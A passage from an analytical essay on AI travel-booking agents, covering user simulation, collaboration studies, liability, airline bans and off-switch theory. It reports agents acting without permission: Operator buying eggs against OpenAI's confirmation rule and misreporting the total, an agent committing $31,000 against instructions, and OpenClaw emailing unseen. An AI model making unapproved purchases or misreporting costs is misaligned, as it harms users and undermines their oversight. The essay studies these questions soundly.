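*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, reached similar conclusions after comparing 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 τ-Bench tasks. The simulated users volunteered complete information early, seldom seemed unsure, and tended to change approach without objecting when the agent made a mistake. This made the agents' job easier, so they succeeded more often than they did with people. The best simulator scored 76 on an index from 0 to 100 of how closely simulators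 resemble real users, while people scored 93 when compared with one another. GPT-4o, which plays the traveller in UserBench, scored 71, and GPT-5.1, which plays the user in *ACCORD*, scored 74.

UserBench and *ACCORD* could be harder than real conversations, so they don't necessarily overestimate agents. Their simulated users are cooperative in tone but withhold preferences by design. A real person who wants a direct flight would often say so when asked, while UserBench's traveller only hints at it. Someone looking at a draft might object to a 6 a.m. flight before the agent asks about it, but *ACCORD*'s user reveals a hard preference only in reply to a direct question.

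The comparisons with people also leave out unformed preferences. Participants in both studies played a customer whose goals the researchers had written, so they weren't deciding what they themselves wanted. *ACCORD*'s simulated user forms a preference as soon as the agent names the right feature, whereas a real traveller might first need to see a photograph, think about it overnight or ask a relative.

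### Working with real people

Collaborative Gym, which Shao and colleagues introduced in December 2024, lets a person and an agent work on the same document. Both can search, edit the plan and send messages at any time. The researchers compared three types of agent:

- An autonomous agent works from the initial request and never contacts the user.
- A collaborative agent can also send messages and wait for the user.
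- A collaborative agent with situational planning, called the "planning agent" below, decides at each step whether to act, send a message or wait, and only then works out the details.

The study began with 102 simulated travel tasks. GPT-4o played the user, whose hidden information was constraints such as a budget limit, so the tasks tested unspoken constraints more than tastes. Each team had 30 steps to finish a plan. In the table, quality is the average score of the finished plans, and the overall score also counts each unfinished plan as zero.

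| Model | Autonomous: finished | Autonomous: quality | Autonomous: overall | Planning: finished | Planning: quality | Planning: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3% | 0.591 | 0.52 | 73.5% | 0.667 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98.0% | 0.615 | 0.60 | 85.3% | 0.703 | 0.60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 0.577 | 0.57 | 94.1% | 0.682 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.5% | 0.646 | 0.48 | 70.6% | 0.707 | 0.50 |

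With every model, the planning agent finished fewer plans, but the ones it finished were better. Overall, collaboration clearly helped only Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The quality scores may overstate the planning agent's ability if the plans it failed to finish were the harder ones. Across the simulated tasks, agents often failed because they ignored messages from the user, who then had to repeat them.

The researchers then recruited 99 people to work with the planning agent, which ran on GPT-4o. They completed 150 sessions, with 50 each for travel planning, data analysis and writing a related-work section. All 150 produced a result, because the participants made sure the work got done. Afterwards, each participant compared the joint result with one that an autonomous agent had made from the initial request.

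| Task | Preferred the joint result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 86% | 76% to 96% |
| Data analysis | 74% | 62% to 86% |
| Related work | 66% | 53% to 79% |

Even the lower end of the interval for travel is well above one half, so chance is a poor explanation for this result.

Three of the researchers also went through the 150 real sessions and 150 simulated ones by hand to see what went wrong. A session could have several types of failure.

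| Type of failure | Example | Real sessions | Simulated sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | The agent works without telling the user what it is doing | 65% | 80% |
| Situational awareness | It treats each request as if nothing had come before | 40% | 47% |
| Planning | It repeats or skips steps | 39% | 43% |
| Environment awareness | It overlooks the limits of its tools | 28% | 13% |
| Personalization | It does not adapt to the user's preferences during the session | 16% | 11% |

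Personalization failures look rare but may be undercounted, because someone reading a session later cannot know about a preference that the agent never elicited and the user never mentioned.

The similar pattern of failures suggests that the simulated users were fairly realistic, and people did little better than chance at telling simulated sessions from real ones. But the planning agent with GPT-4o finished only 73.5% of the simulated travel plans and all of the real ones, so even convincing simulated users can give the wrong idea of how often an agent will succeed.

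### What does the 86% show?

The two plans that each participant compared differed in several ways, so the travel result does not by itself show that people should control the final plan.

The joint plan drew on more information because the collaborative agent could ask about the participant's wishes and respond to comments on drafts, while the autonomous agent had only the initial request. Participants also did some of the work. In the travel sessions, 24% of their actions were in the workspace itself, such as searching or editing, and the rest were mainly messages to the agent. Participants were also judging a plan they had helped to make. Someone who has spent half an hour on an itinerary may like it more for that reason, or may understand it better.

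The agent's tools let it search and edit but not book anything, so the result doesn't show what would have happened if it had paid for a trip without approval. It also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from people having the final say.

An experiment could separate these effects by giving different groups of people different versions of the same agent:

| Version | Agent asks questions | User comments on a draft | Who settles the plan |
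|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | No | No | The agent |
| Questions | Yes | No | The agent |
| Questions and comments | Yes | Yes | The agent |
| Final control | Yes | Yes | The user |

Shao and colleagues in effect compared "request only" with a version that went beyond "final control", since their participants could also edit the plan themselves. The difference between "request only" and "questions" would show how much the answers help. Adding comments would show what people realise only when they see a draft. The last two versions give the agent the same information, so any difference between them would come from letting the user decide. If people in the last group liked their plans no better, the case for final control would have to rest on something else, such as the user's right to decide how to spend her own money.

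Even in this experiment, deciding for themselves might make travellers like a plan more without making it better. Asking them again after their trips would only partly correct for this.

### Stepping in at any time

Shao and colleagues ran another comparison that comes closer to isolating the effect of user control, because both versions used the same agent. Twenty people tried both versions for travel planning. In one, they could edit the plan or send a message at any time. In the other, they had to take turns with the agent, and the website blocked them from acting while the agent worked.

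Participants' average satisfaction was 3.95 out of 5 when they could step in at any time and 3.55 when they had to take turns. Fourteen of the 20 preferred the freer version. This is only suggestive, because a result at least this favourable to the freer version would happen about 6% of the time even if people had no real preference. People liked being able to interrupt, but there is little sign that it led to much better plans, as the quality ratings were 0.84 and 0.81 out of 1. Participants could change the itinerary in both versions, so the results are evidence about control during planning and don't settle the question of who approves the final plan.

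Working at the same time as an agent can also have drawbacks. *Kolab* (2026) analyses screen recordings of professionals working with agents on long tasks. People were less satisfied in sessions where their work and the agent's overlapped more, perhaps because they had to keep track of more. This is only a correlation, and difficult tasks might cause both the overlap and the dissatisfaction. Still, someone planning a trip may be happier if the agent waits for her at important moments and doesn't require her to follow everything it does.

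### Agents from 2026

Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested in these three environments, so the scores may be too low for today's agents. Collaborative Gym's agents ran on models from 2024, UserBench's results date from mid-2025, and the newest models in *ACCORD* came out in late 2025. But at least one model from 2026 still found it hard to draw out preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did far worse in CoShop when it had to learn a shopper's preferences through conversation.

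*CollabSkill* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) paired 93 American freelancers with five agents from early 2026, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The freelancers completed 386 sessions on tasks from their own occupations, such as preparing spreadsheets and slide decks. Two AI agents graded the results out of 100.

To separate a worker's contribution from the agent's, the researchers modelled each grade as

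grade = agent's skill + worker's skill + random error

Because the same worker often used several agents, the worker's skill and the agent's skill could be estimated separately. Among agents working with people, Claude Code ranked first, followed by Codex and then Google's Gemini CLI, but the order was reversed when the agents worked alone. An agent that does well alone is therefore not necessarily the best one to work with.

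The most skilled quarter of workers got better results than the same agents working alone 74% of the time, while the least skilled quarter did so only 27% of the time. The real gap is probably smaller, because the skill estimates came from the same sessions. A worker who was lucky in a few sessions would look skilled and also win more comparisons.

The difference between the 27% and the 86% for travel planning fits the idea that people improve plans largely by supplying information. A freelancer preparing someone else's spreadsheet has no private preferences that count towards the grade, because the instructions set out the task and the AI graders use criteria based on it. The freelancer can improve the result only by adding skill or judgement, and many did not. A traveller planning her own trip knows things the agent doesn't, and she also decides which plan is better. However, the two studies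 differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove this explanation.

In CollabSkill, workers who showed more of a set of 11 skilled behaviours when working with the agent got somewhat better results. Sending more messages didn't predict a better grade.

Shao and colleagues also surveyed 76 of the workers before and after the tasks, using a five-level scale from full agent autonomy to full human involvement. After the tasks, the workers thought agents could handle their work with half a level more autonomy on average, but the amount of autonomy they wanted agents to have did not change significantly. The survey was small and concerned paid work, but it suggests that people may want to stay involved for reasons other than doubts about what an agent can do.

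## What can go wrong when an agent commits to a plan on its own?

Once an agent has paid for the Lisbon traveller's flight, a missed preference can cost her more than the fare, because other bookings depend on the flight.

### How one guess spreads through a trip

Suppose the agent may book anything within her $1,500 budget. The trip could go wrong like this:

1. The agent finds a 6 a.m. flight for $220 and a 10 a.m. flight for $310. She has said nothing about departure times, so it assumes that she would rather save $90. It doesn't mention the assumption.
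2. It spends the $90 on a better room. Because the early flight lands in time, it also puts the tile workshop on the first morning. The trip now costs $1,480.
3. It pays for everything, and none of it is refundable.
4. She opens the confirmation email and sees the departure time.

Before the agent paid, the user could have moved the workshop to another day and taken the later flight and a plainer room for the same total. Now switching to a ten o'clock flight would bring the total to $1,790, which is over her budget, and she would miss a workshop she had paid for. She will probably keep the early flight and get up at three.

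The better room and the morning workshop were both sensible choices for someone happy to fly early. The original guess is therefore hard to spot, because the itinerary is just as coherent if the guess was wrong.

### How quickly guesses add up

An agent planning a trip makes many guesses. If it makes eight, each with a 0.9 chance of being right and all independent of one another, the chance that every guess is right is

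0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

So more than half of such trips contain at least one error. The agent would need about 98.7% accuracy on each of the eight to have a 90% chance of getting them all right.

Guesses about one person are seldom independent, though. Suppose the agent assumes the traveller is a bargain hunter. There is a 0.8 chance that this is correct, in which case all eight guesses are right. Otherwise, each guess has a 0.5 chance of being right. Each guess still has a 0.9 chance of being right overall, but one wrong guess now makes others more likely.

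| | Independent guesses | Guesses from one picture of the user |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors per trip | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance of no errors | 43% | 80% |
| Average number of errors when there are any | 1.4 | 4.0 |

Correlation between the agent's guesses makes both a perfect trip and a terrible one more likely. It also makes checking with the traveller more useful. If she corrects one guess that the agent made because it took her for a bargain hunter, the agent learns that its whole picture of her is wrong. If the guesses were independent, the agent would learn nothing about the other seven from her correction.

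The 43% also treats every error as equally bad. Suppose a wrong guess about the flight, the hotel or the dates would lose her 40 points, and each of the other five would lose her 2. The average loss is then

0.1 × (3 × 40 + 5 × 2) = 13 points

If the agent asks about the three serious matters and gets them right, the average loss falls to 1 point, even though it still guesses about the other five. But the agent may not know which matters are serious. A hard mattress is a small annoyance to most people but ruins the trip for someone with a bad back. Errors can also make each other worse, as when a late dinner comes the night before a dawn flight.

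### Keeping options open

An agent sometimes guesses at tastes that the traveller can't report yet because she doesn't know how she will feel. In those cases, it can try not to decide for her too early.

In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, the economist David Kreps (1979) considered people who choose a menu now and one item from it later. Someone who is certain of her future tastes values a menu exactly as much as its best item. But a person may strictly prefer a menu of two items to a menu with either item alone. Kreps showed how to explain such choices as those of someone uncertain about her future tastes.

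With probabilities, a simple version of the idea is

V(M) = Σ_s P(s) × max_x u(x, s)

where M is a menu, x is an item on it, s is a way her tastes might turn out, and u is how much she would then value the item. Suppose the traveller could spend her second afternoon on a boat or in a museum, and is equally likely to feel lively or tired.

| | She feels lively | She feels tired |
|---|---|---|
| Boat trip | 90 | 10 |
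| Museum | 50 | 70 |

boat only: 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 10 = 50

museum only: 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 70 = 60

both open: 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 70 = 80

Keeping both options open is worth 20 points more than booking the museum. The agent can't gain those points by asking her today, but it could reserve a boat ticket that she can cancel. The gain depends on her making the choice that afternoon, or at least telling the agent how she feels. If the agent chooses without checking, keeping the second option open adds nothing.

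People don't always want more options. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends Kreps's theory to people who sometimes prefer to commit themselves. If the traveller knows that after a long lunch she will nap at the hotel and regret it, she may want a museum ticket she can't return.

She may also undervalue flexibility because she doesn't foresee how her tastes will change. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, worked out when a person's choices show that she has completely overlooked tastes she later turns out to have. If the traveller is sure she will feel lively, she expects 90 points from the boat and sees no reason to pay extra for a ticket she can cancel, although the boat alone is really worth 50. An agent that knows how often visitors tire on their second day could warn her that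 she may be tired.

### When waiting costs more

Waiting to book can cost money because fares may rise. Suppose the traveller is asleep when the agent finds the two flights, and there is a 30% chance that both fares will rise by $60 before she wakes. Waiting then costs her $18 on average. If the agent instead buys the dawn ticket at once and she insists on the later flight, she loses $220.

If there is a 0.3 chance that she would insist, buying now costs her an average of $66 in wasted fares, so the agent should wait. If the chance is 0.05, buying now costs her an average of only $11, and waiting is the worse choice. Buying and waiting cost the same on average when the chance is about 8%. Even when buying is cheaper on average, the agent still needs her permission to spend her money.

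The agent itself often causes much of the delay. In November 2026, a writer for the travel magazine Afar asked Google's Gemini agent to find a nonstop flight from the Washington area to Cancún. The agent took 21 minutes to find one for $767, then stopped for the passenger's details and again for permission to buy. Google's AI Mode, an ordinary search tool that leaves booking to the user, found a flight for $138 less in under ten seconds. After a 21-minute search, spending another minute to approve the result adds little to the risk of losing the fare.

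### Three unwanted commitments

When an agent buys something its user didn't want, it may have missed a preference, disobeyed an instruction or made a mistake. Asking the user a good question could reveal the preference beforehand, but it won't stop the agent from ignoring an instruction or misplacing a decimal point.

The best-documented case appears in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025). The reporter, Geoffrey Fowler, asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. To search, it needed his logins for grocery services, which also gave it access to his saved credit cards. It found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, then switched to the delivery service Instacart. A few minutes after Fowler walked away from his computer, he got a phone alert about a purchase. Operator had bought eggs for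 $13.19, and a tip and fees brought the total to $31.43.

Operator went beyond Fowler's instructions by buying eggs when he had asked it to find them. It also broke OpenAI's rule that it should get the user's confirmation before any purchase. OpenAI admitted that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards and said it was making the confirmation requirements stricter. Operator also wrongly reported the total as $19.68. Fowler remarked that the eggs weren't even organic, which might reflect an unspoken preference, but asking him about it could only have led Operator to buy better eggs without his permission.

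In another of Fowler's tests, Operator looked for a cheaper internet plan and reported one for $13 a month. It had missed a minus sign, and the plan was $13 a month less than the $68 he was paying. Fowler noticed the error on the screen and asked for the full price. Operator then found that the price would rise by $16 after an introductory period. The mistake cost him nothing because neither he nor Operator had signed up for the plan.

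The second case involves much more money and weaker evidence. In 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a technology start-up, asked an AI agent to help him get a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Burg (2026) reports in *United Airlines Moves To Ban Use Of AI Agents In Booking Flights* that Heyneman said the agent went against his instructions and agreed to pay about $31,000 for a corporate sponsorship, money he said he didn't have. If his account is accurate, the agent disobeyed him, and knowing more about his tastes would not have helped. But Burg gives only Heyneman's side and doesn't quote the instructions, so the agent may have misread a vague one.

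An agent can also simply make a mistake. According to Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026), an AI trading bot sent someone $250,000 instead of a small tip. No preference was in doubt, and a limit on payment size could have prevented the error.

None of these cases was caused mainly by an agent missing a latent preference. They are good evidence that an agent shouldn't be able to spend money freely, but weaker evidence that it needs information only the user can supply. Cases of missed preferences may be absent here because they rarely make the news. A traveller may never find out that she could have had a slightly better hotel.

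Three anecdotes can't show how often such things happen either. Agents still buy very little. Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* reports that agents placed only 500 food orders and booked four rides on Uber in the week of Halloween 2026, when Uber handled 320 million trips and deliveries. Afar cites a survey in which 2% of leisure travellers were willing to let an agent book a ticket by itself.

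### Who pays for the agent's mistake?

When a person clicks "buy", that is fairly good evidence that she agreed to the price, but she may have agreed to much less when her agent clicks for her. The payments news site PYMNTS gives the example of someone who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000. She has approved a budget, but the agent can still choose the airline, accept a non-refundable fare and add travel insurance without asking her. Often nobody has a record of which choices the user approved, though some payment systems are now designed to create one.

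Companies have begun to cover agents' actions in their terms, mostly by holding the customer responsible. PYMNTS reports that the retailer Target treats an agent's choices as the customer's own. Several large American banks, including Citibank, JPMorgan and Bank of America, have made similar changes. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* explains that if a customer gives an outside agent access to her account, the banks treat everything it does, including its mistakes, as authorised by her. Citibank's customers bear the loss even if someone hacks the agent, but they take on no extra liability when they use the bank's own AI tools.

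Under terms like these, giving an agent access counts as consent to everything it does with that access. The Lisbon traveller could therefore owe money for a flight she never approved.

Such terms have some justification, because a bank can't easily tell whether an agent misunderstood its user or the user changed her mind. If the bank refunded every purchase that a customer blamed on her agent, some people would take advantage. Shem Malmquist, an aviation safety expert whom Burg interviewed, sees a similar problem for airlines, since passengers could plausibly deny having authorised what an agent agreed to. But a traveller has little way of knowing in advance how reliable her agent is. The developer is better placed to fix the agent, but has less reason to do so if users bear the losses.

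A court or regulator might refuse to enforce a company's terms. Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, calls the legal protections for people whose agents make mistakes "murky". Until the law is clearer, a user would be wise to assume she may have to pay.

### United Airlines' ban

United Airlines has decided not to accept commitments made by unauthorised personal AI agents. On 11 November 2026, it announced in *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) that it would prohibit these agents from using its website and app, or from reaching it through travel agencies and booking sites.

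United cited security and regulation as its reasons. It said that customers who share their login details may expose sensitive information, and that agents may make unintended purchases, change accounts or spend frequent-flyer miles. It also said that automated actions could break federal aviation and transport rules, such as the requirement that a human confirm at check-in that their bags contain no banned substances such as explosives.

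The new rules are broader than these reasons require. Search Engine Journal's *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open* reports that the terms cover an agent even when a person supervises it and approves each action. Under its contract with passengers, United will cancel agents' bookings without notice, although it will honour any made before 11 November. Customers may still use AI to plan a trip if the tool stays off United's site and app. Schlappig (2026), in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*, warns that the wording could also cover tools that search for flights bookable with miles.

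The worry about shared passwords supports a broad rule because it applies whether or not the user approves the booking. The worry about unintended purchases doesn't support banning a purchase whose details the customer has read and approved. The check-in example is an even weaker reason to ban booking, since an agent could buy the ticket and leave the passenger to answer the question about her bags. United did not claim that regulators had prohibited agents from booking flights.

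United also has commercial reasons, which its announcement leaves out. Its chief executive, Scott Kirby, said at an event that week, "I don't want to create another middleman." The airline analyst Henry Harteveldt told CBS News that flight searches cost airlines money and that United probably wants to avoid paying for a surge of searches by bots. He told Afar that airlines also lose chances to sell better seats and extra services when an agent handles the checkout. Islands' *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents From Booking* reports that JetBlue's president, Marty St. George, said airlines are partly concerned that AI intermediaries could eventually ask to be paid. The security concerns may still be sincere, but a company with both motives has less reason to look for a narrower rule.

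Other airlines have kept agents at more of a distance from the payment, or accepted them on conditions. Travel Noire, a travel site, describes three of their policies:

| Airline | Policy |
|---|---|
| Southwest | Customers can search and compare flights in ChatGPT, then buy on Southwest's website |
| Delta | Authenticated AI tools can complete certain bookings, and customers are responsible for authorising them |
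| American | Some AI tools can help with purchases, but the airline monitors automated traffic and may block it |

Retailers are divided too. CNA's *United Airlines moves to block AI agents from its platform* notes that Amazon has blocked Meta's agent Muse, while Walmart has partnered with it.

Because of these differences, an agent has something else to check before it pays. Suppose it buys the Lisbon traveller a ten o'clock United flight, with her full approval, and then books a hotel room that she can't cancel. If United detects that an agent booked the flight, it can cancel the flight without notice, and she would still be committed to the room.

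## Should the user have the last word even over a well-informed agent?

Suppose an agent has planned the Lisbon traveller's trips for years and rarely misjudges what she wants. It has learned that she hates dawn flights, prefers a quiet hotel to a central one and likes making things by hand. Should she still have final control, meaning the power to accept, change or reject a plan before the agent commits to it?

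Someone could argue that the user should have the last word because the agent is still uncertain about her preferences, because she has authority over her own life, because she is responsible for the result, or because the agent might serve somebody else. As the agent learns more about her, some of these arguments weaken more than others.

### The agent may still be wrong

The argument from uncertainty has three premises:

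1. However much the agent has learned, its plan may still be bad for the user.
2. When she sees a plan, she can usually tell whether it is good for her.
3. Checking the plan costs her less than the bad plans she would catch.

If all three are true, the agent should let her check the plan before it commits.

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when this reasoning holds. In their game, a robot is considering an action but isn't sure it would benefit a human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to let it go ahead or switch it off. They proved that if the human always chooses correctly, the robot never does worse on average by waiting, because her decision gives it free information. Waiting is strictly better on average if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad for her.

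A travel plan can take the place of the robot's action. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that a plan is worth 60 points to the traveller and a 0.2 chance that it is worth −100, perhaps because it clashes with something important. Rejecting it is worth 0. The expected results are

committing at once: 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 100 = 28

review by a perfect judge: 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 0 = 48

The traveller isn't a perfect judge. If she wrongly rejects a good plan or wrongly accepts a bad one at the same rate e, then

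review: 0.8 × 60 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 100 × e = 48 − 68e

This is better than committing at once as long as e is below about 0.29. If reading the plan is as bad for her as losing 5 points, the limit falls to about 0.22.

For some users and agents, having the user review the plan does more harm than good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows where to go and the toddler doesn't, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. An adult planning a holiday is a far better judge than the toddler, but her advantage over her agent shrinks as it learns her preferences. The table compares the agent above with one whose plans are good 98% of the time.

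| | Plans good 80% of the time | Plans good 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Committing at once | 28 | 56.8 |
| Review by a perfect judge | 48 | 58.8 |
| Error rate below which review helps | 29% | 3.3% |

With the better agent, the user would gain only 2 points even if she reviewed every plan perfectly, and reviewing would leave her worse off if she wrongly rejected one good plan in 20.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give a general formula for the case where the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

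gain from waiting = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′ is how much more likely the human is to approve an action as its value rises, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her decisions depend on how good the action is. The second is what it would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. As the robot becomes more certain, σ² shrinks, and so does the first term. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a robot that learns a person's preferences from what she communicates. If she sometimes errs, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about her preferences.

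The argument from uncertainty weakens as the agent improves, but more slowly than the table suggests, because the game lets the human only accept or reject a plan, while the traveller can also ask for changes. Suppose that whenever she rejects a plan, the agent quickly finds another that is certain to be worth 50. She then loses 10 points instead of 60 when she wrongly rejects a good plan. With the better agent, review now yields 59.8 − 12.8e and helps whenever e is below about 0.23. A guaranteed replacement is a generous assumption, but being able to change a plan is clearly worth more than only being able to reject it.

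If the 98% is the agent's own estimate, an overconfident agent will skip the review when the traveller most needs it. And as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, an agent could know someone's goals perfectly and still lack a fact that the person has. If the traveller's sister announced this morning that she is getting married on the weekend of the trip, an agent that knew only the traveller's taste in hotels would not know that the plan had to change.

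A developer can also make an agent less certain than the evidence warrants. The agent will then defer more often but be less useful. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, this loss of usefulness was larger when the agent had more options to choose from, and planning a trip involves a great many options.

### When obedience costs the user

A user who has the last word can also insist on something foolish. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives an order in each round and can follow it or do something else. The human knows what she values but sometimes gives a poor order. They compared a robot that always obeys with one that estimates her values from all her orders so far and does whatever is best by that estimate.

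They proved that if the second robot has an accurate model of the human and makes the best use of the evidence, it never does worse on average than the obedient one. If the human is not perfectly rational, it does better. The more mistakes she makes, the greater its eventual advantage, although it takes longer to learn from her. For example, if the traveller, tired after work, tells her agent to book the first hotel on the list, and 20 earlier choices show that she would hate it, obeying her would spoil her trip.

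But this result depends on the robot's model including everything she cares about. In simulations with ten features, robots whose models lacked some features disobeyed more often than they should have, and could do worse than the obedient robot. Robots whose models included irrelevant extra features erred towards obedience and still beat the obedient robot.

Suppose a traveller has a latent preference for quiet, but the agent's model covers only price and distance from the centre, and assumes that everyone wants less of both. She chooses a hotel that is more expensive and farther out because it is quiet. No weighting of price and distance could make that hotel the best choice, so the agent would treat her decision as a mistake. A preference she formed five minutes ago is especially likely to be missing from the model.

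Milli and colleagues suggest having the robot obey every order for a trial period while it checks whether it would have followed each one, judging by that order alone. If it often wouldn't have, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

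Their robot has no way to object, but a planning agent can tell the traveller that the first hotel is above a nightclub and then book it if she still wants it. The warning takes a few seconds and would prevent many of the mistakes that come from simply obeying her.

### Who decides what the instructions leave open?

Better instructions can't remove the need to decide who has the last word. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why by comparing the objectives people give AI systems with contracts.

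A complete contract would state what to do in every situation, but real contracts leave gaps because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and some conditions are hard to describe or verify. Sometimes people also leave a matter open on purpose until they know more. The traveller's request has all four kinds of gap. She had never heard of the tile workshop, she didn't bother to list airlines, she can't define a charming hotel, and she would rather choose restaurants once she knows the weather. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, which have too many possible outputs for anyone to specify the right one in each case.

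Social rules fill some gaps in what people specify. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example, a worker paid to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase that her contract doesn't mention, because she expects to be charged or criticised if she breaks it. They hope AI systems can learn to consult such rules. A travel agent that did so would know without asking that a traveller doesn't want a room with bedbugs. But it couldn't infer from social rules whether she would rather spend her last afternoon painting a tile or sitting by the sea.

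In the economic theory that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe, two parties get the most joint value when control goes to the one whose decisions on matters not settled in writing affect that value more. In business, the best solution is sometimes to sell the firm to the person who runs it. On a holiday, the theory often favours giving control to the traveller, because the value of the trip depends so heavily on what she feels like doing. It can also favour the agent, for example when someone has to choose between connecting flights during an airline strike.

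Keeping control can also have a drawback. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a model by the economists Aghion and Tirole in which an agent who is likely to be overruled has less reason to gather information. A human travel agent might stop researching small hotels for a client who always picks a chain. Whether an AI agent would do the same depends on how its developer trained it.

The theory of incomplete contracts explains why it matters who has authority over decisions the contract leaves open, but under that theory, the authority should go to whoever would produce the better result. If the agent produced better results in every case, it would have control.

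### It is her trip

The argument from authority doesn't depend on who would produce the better result:

1. A competent adult has the right to make decisions that mainly affect her own time and money.
2. A private holiday is a decision of this kind.
3. The right to make a decision includes the power to refuse someone else's choice before it takes effect.

The traveller should therefore have final control over her holiday. None of the premises is about what the agent knows, so she should have that control even if the agent could predict her choices perfectly, just as you should get to order your own dinner even if a friend always guesses what you want.

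The second premise limits the conclusion. If three friends are coming along, for example, the decision isn't hers alone.

There is some evidence that people care about permission separately from quality. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files and send email, for five everyday tasks. When asked to draft and send an email to a professor, the agent sent it without showing the students a draft, and all 20 named this as the riskiest part of the task. Asked how much they wanted the agent to check with them before acting, they gave an average of 4.65 out of 5 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. The researchers call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning unhappiness that an agent did something without permission, even though it did it competently.

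The study doesn't fully separate authority from information, though. The email was also rated the least successful task, at 3.70 out of 5, while the other tasks scored at least 4.30. One student who had told OpenClaw to send the email still thought it should have waited, for a reason that concerns what the student knew and the agent didn't: "Simply because I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context."

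Developers could also make respect for people's power to decide part of an agent's goal. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a robot that tries to preserve people's ability to reach their goals. In simple models, such a robot would ask for confirmation in case the human had made a mistake. It would also make binding promises about how it will respond to her commands, so that she can plan better.

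One could object that a right to refuse does not help someone who uses it badly, since she loses by rejecting a plan that really is better for her. Defenders of the argument can accept this, because people are allowed to take dull jobs and unwise holidays, and others may warn them but usually may not decide for them. Anyone who thinks that only well-being matters will reject the first premise, and facts about agents will not settle that disagreement.

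A harder objection accepts all three premises. If the decision is the traveller's, she can decide to let the agent make it.

### The case for full delegation

A user who tells a trusted friend to book whatever he likes has authorized his choice. She could do the same for an agent by giving it a standing permission, which is consent given in advance to any action within stated limits. If the agent then insisted on her approval for every booking, it would be ignoring a decision she had already made.

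A user might have good reasons to delegate. Comparing hotels is tedious, and many people have children or jobs that leave them little time for it. If an agent's plans are good 98% of the time, she may not think it worth spending ten minutes checking each one to catch the other 2%. She may also enjoy a surprise.

Jiang, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Full Delegation*, want agents to take over people's routine decisions, with humans involved only "for final approval if necessary". The researchers, who worked at Meta, argue that an agent has to earn this trust by how it works as well as by its results. They propose judging agents on accuracy, proactivity, efficiency and credibility, and trained a travel agent called APEC-Travel to do well on all four:

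1. They invented travellers by assigning values to 54 details, such as budget, preferred airline and need for disability access.
2. A large language model, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote conversations between these travellers and a travel agent.
3. They trained a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to imitate the agent in these conversations.
4. The trained agent held pairs of new conversations with simulated travellers, and further training made it more likely to behave as it had in the better one of each pair.

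The score that decided which conversation was better was

reward = 0.1 × accuracy + 0.9 × conduct

where accuracy measures how well the agent's picture of the traveller matched the hidden details, and conduct is a language model's rating of how well the agent set priorities, took the initiative and cleared up ambiguities.

The researchers then tested the agent on 1,000 new simulated travellers. The "critical" details are the 20% that a language model rated as most important to each traveller. Accuracy runs from 0 to 1.

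| Agent | Average length in rounds | Accuracy, all details | Accuracy, critical details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 15.5 | 0.231 | 0.301 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, untrained | 15.5 | 0.243 | 0.308 |
| APEC-Travel | 9.8 | 0.279 | 0.425 |

APEC-Travel learned more in shorter conversations than a model almost nine times its size. Another version of the training raised accuracy on critical details to 0.458 but left conversations about as long as those of the untrained models.

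These scores are much too low to justify full delegation. A traveller whose agent misjudged most of what mattered to her would want to see the plan. The agent may be somewhat better than its scores, because the researchers examined 20 conversations with low accuracy and attributed only four to the agent's errors. They attributed 13 to errors by the model playing the traveller or the one that recorded her preferences. More recent models would probably do better too. But APEC-Travel produced no itineraries and booked nothing, and no real person delegated a trip to it. The experiment is about learning preferences efficiently, which would be just as useful to an agent that asked for approval.

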